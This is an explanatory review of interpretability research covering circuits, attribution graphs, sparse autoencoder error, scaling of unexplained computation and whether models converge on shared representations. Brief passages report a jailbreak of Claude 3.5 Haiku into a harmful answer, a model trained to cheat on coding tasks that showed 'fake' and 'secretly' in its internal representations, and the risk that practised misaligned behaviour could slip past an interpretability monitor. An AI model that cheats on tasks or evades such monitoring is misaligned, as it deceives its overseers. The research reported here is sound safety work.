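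It was harder to determine exactly which features the correct letter heads respond to. The researchers could reduce the information each head uses for this choice to three dimensions without hurting its performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item", in which case the heads should work with any labels. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the reduced version recovered only between a third and a half of the measured performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently use both list position and the particular letters A to D.

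The Chinchilla study doesn't show that heads in large models are harder to describe than heads in small ones, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task and so provide no comparison. A description of heads in GPT-2 small might also fail on unusual inputs if researchers tested it the same way. The study also explains much of how Chinchilla outputs the right letter once it has determined the answer, but not how it determines which answer is right.

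### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Patching works best when researchers have chosen a task in advance and can write pairs of prompts for it. Anthropic developed a method that starts from a single prompt and graphs the features that led to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

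The method begins with a replacement model, in which learned features take the place of the MLP neurons. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and every later one. If a₁, a₂, … are the lists of feature activations at each layer, the reconstructed MLP output at layer n is

ŷₙ = W₁ₙa₁ + W₂ₙa₂ + … + Wₙₙaₙ,

where each W is a table of learned weights. Unlike an SAE's features, these stand in for the computation between the MLPs' inputs and outputs, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another.

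The replacement is imperfect. For the 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts, although these left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms that make up the difference, and fix the attention weights at the values the original model used. The output then matches the original exactly, and the effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

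effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t).

Suppose two features connect to a "say Austin" feature. A "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5, so it contributes 2. A "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection strength of 1, so it contributes 3, for a total input of 5. The graph shows these contributions as links, which researchers can follow back to the words of the prompt.

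The full graph can have millions of links even for a short prompt, so researchers keep only the most influential parts. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. The reduced graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, which they then group by hand.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) check their conclusions by changing activations in the original model, because the replacement model could reach the right answer in a different way. When they replaced Haiku's "Texas" features with "California" ones on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento".

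Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, they explained only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained person can usually get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. The estimate is informal and covers one model, so it can't show whether the success rate falls as models get larger.

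Measurements of the replacement models give a rough idea of how the amount to explain changes with scale. The 18-layer model's replacement had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. Haiku's had 30 million, with 235 active, yet its reconstruction error was nearly twice as large. This suggests that more is happening on each token in Haiku, though the researchers didn't match the number of features to the size of each model.

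The graphs also miss much of what the earlier studies explained. Because the graphs treat attention weights as fixed, they show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Haiku's graph shows that the model produced "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but it omits the match with "Aunt" that defines an induction head. On a multiple-choice question, the graph omits the step that selects the right answer, which was the focus of the Chinchilla study. So researchers can't use these graphs alone to check whether circuits from the older studies exist in Haiku.

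### The Dallas circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues, however, found a close match for Haiku's Dallas circuit in another company's model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They traced the same question through its neurons without training a replacement model.

They rank neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, which is each neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the answer's score changes with that activation. They calculate that rate on a simplified copy of the model, in which the non-linear steps are fixed at their values for the prompt. One backward pass through the network gives estimates for all the neurons. In the base version of the model, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference for the correct verb form almost perfectly in sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". This was an ordinary model, whereas Gao and colleagues had to train special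 models to get small circuits.

For the Dallas question, the method picked out 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Anthropic had found the same groups in Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way, but changing the "state" group left the top answer the same. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

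The match is impressive because the two studies used different models and units. But Arora and colleagues knew what Anthropic had found before they chose and grouped the neurons, and they left more than 200 neurons out of the simplified circuit. The experiments show that the groups matter, but not that they make up the whole mechanism. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

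### What a small circuit can tell researchers about a large model

The strongest argument for studying small models is that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with one. A researcher who knows how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" can look for name-mover heads in a larger model straight away. The Pythia results suggest that this will often work for simple tasks, although the researcher will have to find the individual heads again.

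But finding a familiar circuit doesn't rule out other mechanisms for the same behaviour. GPT-2 small already had backup heads that took over only when researchers switched off the usual ones. In Chinchilla, the two components with the largest direct effects on the answer had much smaller effects when the rest of the network could respond, perhaps because later parts compensated. Such redundancy can make an important part look unimportant in a patching experiment.

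Several mechanisms can also work at once. Lindsey and colleagues call this "the rule, not the exception" in Haiku. Besides the path through "Texas", they found direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin". When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, another computes that it ends in 5, and the model combines the two results to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, which is roughly the right size but has the wrong last digit. Someone who found only one of these paths could describe it correctly and still be unable to predict the answer.

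This matters most for safety. An auditor might find that a large model refuses a dangerous request using a circuit already known from a small one, but that would not rule out a second circuit that leads the large model to comply. Lindsey and colleagues found such competing circuits in Haiku in one case where a user tricked it into starting to answer a harmful request.

Two models may also appear to share a circuit only because the description is too coarse to tell their circuits apart. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that attention heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic. Two heads that both copy names in one kind of sentence could do quite different things in other text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had worked out what name-mover heads do across ordinary text.

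Finally, researchers can't use small models to study abilities those models lack. Tigges and colleagues think harder tasks may not follow the pattern they found, since there are more ways to solve them. The way Haiku writes rhyming poems surprised Lindsey and colleagues, who had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the model had written a word of the next line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Lindsey and colleagues think mechanisms will become harder to guess in advance as models become more capable.

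## What current methods leave unexplained

Anthropic's attribution graphs need error terms because learned features never reproduce a model's activations exactly. The size of these errors roughly measures how much the features leave unexplained. Larger dictionaries of features reduce the errors, but apparently not to zero. A dictionary of fixed size leaves more unexplained in larger models.

### Two ways to measure coverage

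McDougall and colleagues used two standard measures for their SAEs. The first compares the reconstruction, x̂, with the real activations, x:

share of variance unexplained = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²),

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1. The second measure is the added loss. Researchers replace the real activations with the reconstruction while the model is running, and measure how much worse its next-token predictions become.

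A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still raise the model's loss substantially when its reconstructions replace them, because variance reflects the size of an activation and not its effect. Suppose activations have two entries. The first is 10 or −10, depending on the topic, and the second is 1 or −1, depending on whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. An SAE that reproduces the first entry and always sets the second to 0 explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99 percent. But if the model uses the second entry to choose between "is" and "are", the probability of the right word might fall from 98 percent to 50 percent. The loss on that word would then rise from 0.02 to 0.69.

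In Gemma 3, too, SAEs for the residual stream left about as much variance unexplained as SAEs for attention and MLP outputs, but they increased the model's loss more.

Added loss is hard to judge on its own, so many studies compare it with the loss added by setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream ruins a model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. By this standard, a 16-million-feature SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) recovered 98.2 percent of GPT-4's performance. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much pretraining compute a model would need to match GPT-4's loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place, which was 10 percent of what GPT-4 used.

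Even that figure overstates how much of GPT-4 people understood. The SAE replaced the activations at only one layer, five sixths of the way through, and the rest of the model ran as usual. Many of its features also lacked a single clear meaning. A reconstruction doesn't explain how the model computed the features or what it does with them. The result is therefore consistent with Jacob Hilton's estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models.

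### How error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token. With 32 active features, it reduces to

share of variance unexplained ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20,

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The first term shrinks slowly, since halving it takes about 71 times as many features. The second term doesn't shrink at all. The formula implies these shares of unexplained variance:

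| Features in dictionary | 32 active per token | 128 active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 | 42% | 34% |
| 16.8 million | 30% | 23% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 18% |

The last row is an extrapolation, but including a floor made the formula fit much better. The researchers suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or something like noise, that an SAE cannot capture. Allowing more active features lowers the floor but gives people more features to read on every token.

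"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" also reports results for sparse autoencoders trained on models smaller than GPT-4 that share its architecture and training set-up. With 32 active features per token, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as dictionaries grew. This is fairly direct evidence that larger models have more to explain. However, if larger models use more features per token, the limit of 32 may handicap them more.

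### The error that larger dictionaries do not remove

Researchers call the part of a model's activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct its dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B (*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). If the error consisted only of features missing from the SAE's dictionary, a linear function of the activations should predict much of it. They fitted such a function and split the error into the linear part it predicted and a nonlinear remainder. The linear part averaged about half of the error but ranged from 15 to 72 percent.

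Larger dictionaries mainly reduced the linear part. In the middle layers of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma models, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. In other layers it fell slightly.

When Engels and colleagues added the linear or nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part, so the nonlinear part matters to the model's output. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 percent of its variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the linear part, and found slightly less interpretable features. A better method of choosing which features to activate reduced the total error by 3 to 5 percent but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

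Some of this error may come from the SAE rather than from anything strange in the model. For the one SAE tested this way, its output predicted half of the variance in the nonlinear part of the error. If the SAE is the source, a better tool might remove error that a larger dictionary cannot.

Both of these studies date from 2024, and newer work has not settled the question. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues still listed as an open problem how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. Their published comparison of sparsity and accuracy covers only the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. Anthropic's replacement for its 18-layer model matched only half of the original's top predictions, but this test was harder because the replacement stood in for all the MLP layers at once.

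### A long tail of rare skills

The features that a dictionary lacks could be extremely numerous if most of them are rare. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn separate skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, in order of how often each helps to predict text. Suppose the k-th most common skill helps on a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(a+1)), and every skill reduces the loss by the same amount where it applies. After a network has learned n skills, its excess loss, meaning the loss that better models could still remove, comes from all the skills it lacks:

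excess loss ∝ Σ k^(−(a+1)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−a) / a.

To halve the excess loss, the network must therefore learn 2^(1/a) times as many skills. If a is 0.1, that factor is 2¹⁰, or about a thousand. The rarest skill it has learned is then about 2,000 times as rare as the previous rarest.

In such a model, coverage depends greatly on whether researchers count skills or how often they are used. Suppose researchers have explained all of a small model's million skills, and then turn to a larger model with half the excess loss. They would know only 0.1 percent of the larger model's skills, but those would account for 87 percent of its skill use. This might be enough to understand how it processes most ordinary text, but a rare, dangerous ability would probably be among the skills they had never examined.

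Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks, some much more common than others, and showed that learning can work this way. The networks learned each task suddenly, while their average loss fell smoothly. In six Pythia models, loss fell with size at a rate that implies a = 0.083, so halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills.

The researchers also tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which weights the smallest Pythia model would have to change to predict them better. The group sizes suggested that a is about 0.24. This is within their wide margin of error, but at that value halving the excess loss would take only about 18 times as many skills. The tail may therefore be long, but its length is very uncertain.

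The assumptions are also doubtful. The researchers said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete units. Predictions of most tokens improved at several network sizes instead of jumping at one, which could mean that each token depends on several skills or that learning is gradual. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that when skill frequencies are proportional to 1/k, the model predicts a scaling exponent of zero for network size, which disagrees with observations.

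Frequency doesn't fully determine the order in which networks learn skills either. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found that small networks tended to learn common skills first, but that difficulty and prerequisites mattered too. When composite tasks were common enough, the networks mostly learned them before the simpler tasks they were built from. Two networks could therefore end up with different skills for the same task, and an explanation of one might not apply to the other. Researchers still find the original model useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to derive a formula for training on limited text.

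The same mathematics can describe SAEs, with features in place of skills. But Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, warn that a larger dictionary may not find proportionally more features. Some concepts may vary continuously, for instance around a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss by using more entries that each cover a smaller part of the circle. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries found only 3 million features, because a single common feature took up most of the rest. In some toy examples, the SAEs soon stopped assigning more entries to such a feature. The researchers couldn't tell which case real networks resemble.

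### The part a model can put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a study that took a different approach. Instead of reconstructing all the activations, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for those that a model is ready to express in words. Its main tool, the J-lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

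J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(current layer),

where h is the residual stream. Combining J with the matrix that scores possible next tokens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity along that direction tends to make the model produce the token, either immediately or later. The averaging excludes directions that promote a word only in one unusual context.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

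"J-space" is the researchers' name for the activations that can be built from a few of these directions. It makes up a small share of the model's activity but has a large effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each item's representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, then tried replacing each part with the corresponding part from another item.

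| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions meaningfully active at once | About 25 |
| Share of activation variance in the J-space | At most 10% |
| Share of a typical concept's representation in the J-space | 6–7% |
| New item among the top five answers after swapping the J-space part | 59% of trials |
| New item among the top five answers after swapping the rest | 5% of trials |

Much of what lies outside the J-space seems to be routine processing. When the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a range of layers, Sonnet could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. In the most severe version of the test, its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, and it translated and summarised worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The SAE features that didn't align with the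 J-space mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model called a Spanish passage French but still continued it in Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this to how people speak grammatically without thinking about grammar.

Routine processing can still matter for safety. In another test, the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, so it must have tracked their length, but numbers appeared in the J-space only when the researchers asked about the length. A model can therefore use information that the J-lens doesn't reveal, and the researchers warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might also bypass the J-space.

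Signs of misbehaviour showed up in the cases the researchers tested. For example, a model whose training led it to cheat on coding tasks had words such as "fake" and "secretly" in its J-space even on ordinary coding requests. However, the researchers already knew this model was misaligned, so the result doesn't show how often the lens would miss a problem nobody suspected. The basic J-lens also covers only concepts that a single token can name. Some of what it leaves unread could be reasoning with concepts that need several words, or for which there are no words.

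### How the remainder changes with scale

Current evidence suggests that the unexplained share grows with model size if researchers don't enlarge their tools. This evidence includes the results for the GPT-4 family and the higher reconstruction error of Claude 3.5 Haiku's replacement model. It is unclear whether the share would still grow if dictionaries were scaled up along with models.

The J-lens results are more encouraging for one part of the computation, the unspoken intermediate steps in reasoning. Swapping such a step, as in the spider example, produced the expected new answer in 54 percent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, so these steps were at least as accessible in the larger models. But the table's figure for the J-space's share of activity comes from Sonnet alone, and showing how that share changes with scale would require measuring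 it in models of several sizes.

If the long-tail model is roughly right, larger models add mostly rare skills, so the unexplained remainder probably also becomes more specialised. Engels and colleagues mainly varied the size of the dictionary, so their results don't show whether the persistent nonlinear part makes up a larger share of larger models.

Whether coverage appears to fall can depend on how it is measured. Suppose that a model's excess loss is proportional to its training compute to the power of −0.05. A small model has an excess loss of 1.0, a large one has 0.5, and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction adds 0.05 to each. Measured by added loss, the two SAEs are equally good. But the small model now performs like one trained with 38 percent of its compute, and the large model like one trained with 15 percent.

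The sparse autoencoders for Gemma 3 would let researchers compare both measures across model sizes. Even then, an average over ordinary text could hide large errors on rare behaviour.

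## Whether large models converge on the same representations

If different models had the same features, explaining the ones that current dictionaries miss would take less work, because researchers could study one large model and reuse much of the result on the next. There is evidence that models become more alike as they get more capable, but studies from 2026 suggest that the resemblance between different kinds of model is coarser than it first appeared.

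### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should recover that world's structure.

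Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. First, fewer representations work well for thousands of tasks at once than for a single task such as telling cats from dogs. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best of these representations. Third, training favours simple solutions over the many convoluted ones that a large network could also use to fit its data, perhaps more strongly as networks grow. They did not test these causes separately.

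They did prove a version of the claim for an idealised world, in which every picture and every caption corresponds to exactly one event. They considered networks that learn to tell observations that occur close together from random pairs. Given enough data, such a network can make the similarity of two observations, a and b, equal to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If lemons and limes each appear in 1 percent of scenes, and together in 0.5 percent, the ratio is 50 and its logarithm is about 3.9. A network trained on pictures of those scenes and one trained on captions would arrive at the same number. But real captions leave things out, and a sentence about freedom of speech has no obvious picture, so the proof doesn't cover real data.

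### Comparing nearest neighbours

To test real networks, Huh and colleagues checked whether two models give the same items the same nearest neighbours. Each model turns every item into a list of activations, and an item's nearest neighbours are the items with the most similar lists. An image model gets the pictures and a language model gets their captions. Here is an invented example with five items and one neighbour each:

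| Item | Nearest in image model | Nearest in language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Lion | Lion | Yes |
| Lion | Cat | Cat | Yes |
| Lemon | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | Yes |
| Tennis ball | Lemon | Tennis racket | No |
| Tennis racket | Tennis ball | Tennis ball | Yes |

Four of the five neighbours match, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated models would score 0.25 on average, because each item has four possible neighbours. With n items and k neighbours each, the score is the average fraction of each item's k neighbours that the two models share, and the chance level is k/(n − 1). The method compares neighbours instead of activations because the two models' lists of activations can have different lengths and no common order, which would make a direct comparison meaningless.

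Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with one another than weaker models did. Huh and colleagues then compared language models with image models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using ten neighbours per item. Better language models shared more neighbours with image models, but even the best-matched pair shared only about 1.6 out of ten on average, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

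### Translating between models without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in the same way, researchers should be able to match their representations without knowing which ones come from the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole passage. They trained a translator on a million embeddings from each of two models, with no passage in common. The training rewarded translations that another network couldn't distinguish from real embeddings, matched the originals when translated back, and preserved the similarities between passages.

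Translated embeddings were closest to the right one among 8,192 candidates in 82 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the pair of models. Some pairs were easy because three of the five models were built on the same older network, BERT, and their embeddings already matched almost perfectly without translation. But for the other pairs, untranslated embeddings almost never matched, so the translator had found real common structure.

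The translators had trained on questions and Wikipedia text, and most of them did much worse on medical records. For most pairs in which at least one model wasn't built on BERT, accuracy fell below 30 percent, and for one pair it was 1 percent. Either the models have less structure in common on medical text, or the translators hadn't learned it. The five models ranged only from 109 to 278 million parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are easier to translate.

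### Neurons that recur across models

Models can arrange their inputs similarly without having similar neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared the neurons of five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had counterparts in the other models that consistently activated on the same inputs, but the neurons that did usually had clear interpretations. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that over 80 percent of such neurons still have counterparts at later stages of training, and that switching them off significantly worsens the models' predictions.

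In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) examined how the number of shared neurons changes with model size. They compared models from different families and counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most strongly correlated neuron in the other model. They call matching neurons Rosetta neurons, a name from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which found them in a range of image models.

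In language models with about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, the number of matches grew in proportion to N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α was between 0.5 and 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about ten times as many matches, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

The matched neurons also seemed to become clearer with scale. In larger language models, they promoted narrower sets of words, while the average breadth for other neurons barely changed. More of the matched neurons also responded to code and mathematics. One neuron in a Pythia model picked out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages almost perfectly.

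Dravid and colleagues explain this with a version of the superposition hypothesis. They assume that the r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), with β above 1, and that a network has a limited capacity, proportional to N, for keeping features separate. If the network allocates this capacity optimally, the number of features clean enough to match grows as N^(1/β). The observed values of α imply a β of about 1.4 to 2. As the network grows, its important features become cleaner, but it also adds many less important ones that remain mixed.

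This would help explain why known concepts tended to need fewer neurons in larger models, while OpenAI's average explanation scores fell. But a neuron can be readable without having a counterpart in another model, because two models may divide the same things differently. The measures of clarity are also indirect, so these results don't refute Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable.

### Features that depend on the dictionary

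Researchers can also compare SAE features between models, but even SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. The SAEs shared only 30 percent of their features. Two models could therefore have identical representations and still appear to have mostly different features.

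The features that do recur seem to matter more. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that these features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Different SAEs still tended to find the same small group of dimensions but divided it into different features, so comparing groups of features may be more reliable than comparing individual ones.

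### Scores that rise with width and depth

The trend towards agreement could partly reflect how researchers measure it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of items, instead of only the nearest neighbours. If researchers pair the items at random, its average is not zero but

√(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1),

where n is the number of items and D₁ and D₂ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly how many directions their activations spread over. With 1,024 items, two unrelated representations with an effective dimension of 100 would score about 0.10. At 400, they would score 0.39. Wider models can therefore look more alike without having anything in common.

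Greater depth can also raise similarity scores by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models offer 144 comparisons and two 48-layer models offer 2,304.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for both problems. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, with the captions shuffled so that they no longer matched the pictures. They then set the zero point at a score that unrelated representations would exceed at most 5 percent of the time. This reduced the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, because the chance level of that score doesn't depend on width. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to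 each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

The correction may have removed too much. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the zero point for the best pair of layers can rise faster with model size than the score itself. When they fixed the layers in advance, corrected CKA still tended to rise with size in all four model families they tested. The original method's cap on unusually large activations mattered just as much. Without it, both CKA and nearest-neighbour agreement fell with size at the middle layers of one family. It is still unclear whether models converge on a common overall geometry, and even the nearest-neighbour trend depends on how researchers process the activations.

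### Larger test sets and better captions

In the five-item example, both models matched the lemon to the tennis ball only because there was no other fruit. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a set of 1,024 pictures has the same problem. In a larger set, an image model might match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model might match it to one of the same make.

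Enlarging the set to 15 million items lowered the score for one image model and one language model from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When the number of neighbours was always 1 percent of the set, agreement between image and language models stayed stable as the set grew. On a set of a million items, better language models still agreed more with the image model by this coarser measure, but that trend disappeared with ten neighbours.

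Shi and colleagues point out that an item's ten nearest neighbours cover a smaller region when there are more items, so the fall comes at least partly from testing finer distinctions. The original result is therefore more incomplete than mistaken. The two kinds of model agree about broad categories, and agree more when the language model is stronger, but there is little sign that they converge on finer distinctions.

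Koepke and colleagues also reported that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on the Wikipedia pictures. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to poor captions. They compared 21 language models, including recent ones, with the image model DINOv3. For each set of captions, they correlated agreement with scores on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge:

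| Captions | Correlation with MMLU score |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 |
| Short, machine-written | 0.26 |
| Detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| The detailed captions cut to about a tenth of their length | 0.59 |

The trend was strongest with good captions, even short ones. There was no significant correlation for mathematical reasoning. With good captions, the best image and language models scored above 0.3, well below the score of about 0.5 for models of the same kind. In the language models analysed this way, about 100 of the 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions captured most of the agreement. Most of what a language model represents could therefore differ from what an image model represents without lowering the score much.

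Caption wording can also affect which language models appear most similar to image models. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) reports that language models differ in how consistently they represent two captions of the same scene, and that correcting for this changes the ranking.

Language models don't fully agree with each other either. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) compared distances between sentences in 16 models. The average correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only 0.10 among the closest pairs. This drop may arise partly because close pairs vary less in distance, which tends to lower correlations. The results don't contradict those of Gröger and colleagues, because Wu and Khosla measured how much models agree, while Gröger and colleagues measured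 how agreement changes with ability.

### Shared data and shared architecture

Models could also agree because they trained on the same data. Koepke and colleagues note that we should expect agreement about broad categories from overlapping internet data alone. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares three families of language models with different architectures and finds that agreement between them grows with size, to above 0.7. But all three trained on the same text, so they could be converging on that text rather than on the world it describes.

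Architecture can produce agreement even without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. Some agreement is therefore not evidence of learning, as with the SAE scores that Heap and colleagues tested. The matches between neurons are better evidence of learned agreement, since they were rare in untrained networks.

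If developers keep using similar data and designs, the cause of agreement matters less to a researcher who only wants to reuse findings on the next model. It matters more for predicting whether models will still agree if developers change their data or designs. For example, models that learn mainly from their own experiments might converge only if the Platonic explanation is right.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

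The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has done much to develop, is the related claim that many different minds, including people and AI systems, will tend to settle on the same concepts. The proposed reason is that the world is structured so that some ways of summarizing it are more useful than others.

*Natural Latents* (2025) states part of this idea mathematically. Roughly, a natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything separate parts of the world have in common and can be worked out from any one of those parts. If two people each toss the same bent coin a thousand times, the coin's bias is approximately a natural latent. Someone who knows the bias can't predict one set of tosses any better by seeing the other, and either set is enough to estimate the bias. The exact order of heads in one set is not a natural latent, because the other set doesn't reveal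 it.

If two observers use natural latents for the same parts of the world, their latents must be equivalent, so translation between them is possible in principle. The paper also gives reasons to expect capable systems to use natural latents. A system with limited room for information benefits from the smallest summary that still allows good predictions, and one that can't rely on any single input benefits from tracking what many inputs reveal.

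These reasons are informal, and natural latents may not exist for every part of the world. The mathematics also doesn't show that networks learn them in training, or store them in a form researchers can extract. Even so, the hypothesis is more directly relevant to interpretability than nearest-neighbour scores are, because it concerns which variables a system uses and whether another observer could have the same ones.

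### From agreement to understanding

Two networks can have identical nearest neighbours and still differ in how readable their parts are, so this kind of convergence has no direct bearing on readability. Suppose someone rotates a network's residual stream and adjusts the surrounding weights to compensate. The distances between inputs stay the same, so the score is 1, but each entry in the stream is now a mixture of the old ones.

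Convergence could still reduce the effort of studying new models. *Position* (2025) argues that the leading AI companies should have to release small versions of their models, partly because a method for steering a model with 1 billion parameters should work on the same concepts in one with 70 billion. It cites the Platonic hypothesis in support. The higher agreement between language models makes such transfer more plausible than the image comparisons do, but researchers would still have to find the corresponding direction in the larger model and test it.

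Similar representations also don't guarantee similar abilities. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* tested how well models of about 2.8 billion parameters could recall facts from early in a long text. Pythia, a transformer, was right 34.5 percent of the time, while Mamba and RWKV, which belong to two other model families, were right 5 and 0 percent of the time. Agreement between representations did not predict these gaps. *Convergence Without Understanding* similarly concludes that models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters represent their inputs alike but reason differently. A researcher who had explained one model's representations might still know little about how another model uses similar ones.

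A similarity score also cannot establish what a representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. One model might represent wolves, and another might represent anything that is a wolf or a husky in snow. The two would look identical on a test set without huskies in snow, even though an explanation that was right for the first would be wrong for the second.

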